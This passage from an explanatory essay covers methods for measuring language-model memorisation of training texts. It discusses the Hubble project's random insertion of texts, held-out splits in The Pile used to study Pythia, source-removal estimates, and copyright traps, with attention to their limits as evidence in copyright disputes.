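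The number of dimensions matters even more. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, shrinking a shape by 1% in every direction removes 99.996% of its volume. So even if a collection is so dense that removing any one work barely moves the boundary, nearly all the outputs by volume could still be violations. The theorem holds for any fixed number of dimensions, but the collection it requires may contain far more works than people will ever write.

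Liang and Lu suggest, but don't measure, that literary fiction and avant-garde art may have heavy tails, while genre fiction and commercial films may have light ones. Even if they are right, the light-tailed result applies to qualities that many works share. A model trained on a million detective stories may not need any particular one to learn the genre, but the others don't make that story's exact sentences easier to predict.

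### Inserting texts at random

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the texts before training. In the Hubble project, Wei and colleagues collected book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts, and removed 7,540 matching documents from the training data. They then inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. The texts that were never inserted show how well the model predicts such material without training on it. Because the assignment was random, a large average difference between the groups must come from the insertions.

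One training run can test thousands of texts this way. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, and models that received only one kind of text behaved like the model that received all of them, so the experiments hardly affected each other. Some texts came in pairs of paraphrases. The researchers inserted one of each pair at random, then checked which one the model preferred. Because both versions mean the same thing, a preference for the inserted one shows that the model has learned its wording.

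The core models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies had less effect on models trained on the larger set. The smaller models largely forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training and best retained those that appeared only in the last quarter. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably improved how well the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted it, but a verbatim extraction test showed no difference until there were 16 copies.

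Training the eight core models took about 6.5 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than 1% of a 10^25-operation training run, but still too much for most universities. *Train Once, Answer All* further reduces the compute needed by combining several unrelated experiments in one run.

A developer may already have a random split without having planned one. The creators of The Pile set aside some documents at random for testing, and repeated certain sources up to three times to give them more weight. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this split to study Pythia, which trained on The Pile. The researchers compared up to 1,000 training documents from each source with test documents from the same source. The 6.9-billion-parameter model predicted both about equally well, and they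 concluded that including and repeating a document had little effect on how well the model memorised it.

That conclusion is probably right for a typical document, but overdetermination would produce the same result. If the training data contains near copies of a test document, the model has still had access to its content, and the comparison understates what the model has memorised. Wei, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one document can affect the memorisation of another, but argue that the effect is usually small.

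They also estimated what would happen if Pythia's developers had left out a whole source. They counted how many similar snippets each source had across the data and used the count to predict the model's loss. For most sources the predicted change was small, because most of the similar text lay in other sources. The exceptions included FreeLaw, a collection of legal documents that mostly resemble each other. The estimate rests only on a correlation across 22 sources, so it is better for choosing which retraining experiment to run than for replacing one.

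None of these designs can show what a finished commercial model learned from a particular book. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models, and dilution alone makes it risky to apply the Hubble results to it. An average over randomly chosen books is also a poor guide to the one in a lawsuit, since memorisation varies so much between books. Developers could hold out a random sample of works from each new model, as Wei, Wang and colleagues recommend. This would cost very little, but they would have to do it before training and also find near copies of the held-out works.

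Authors can do some of the randomising themselves with copyright traps. An author could generate 1,000 similar sequences, hide one of them at random in a web page, and keep the others secret. If a model never trained on the page or a copy of it, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it predicts the hidden sequence best. Other texts are unlikely to contain the sequence, which avoids the problem of duplicates. But the author needs access to the model's probabilities, and earlier traps had to be repeated up to 1,000 times to work. A positive result also shows only that the model trained on the page, not how much of the author's own writing it has stored.
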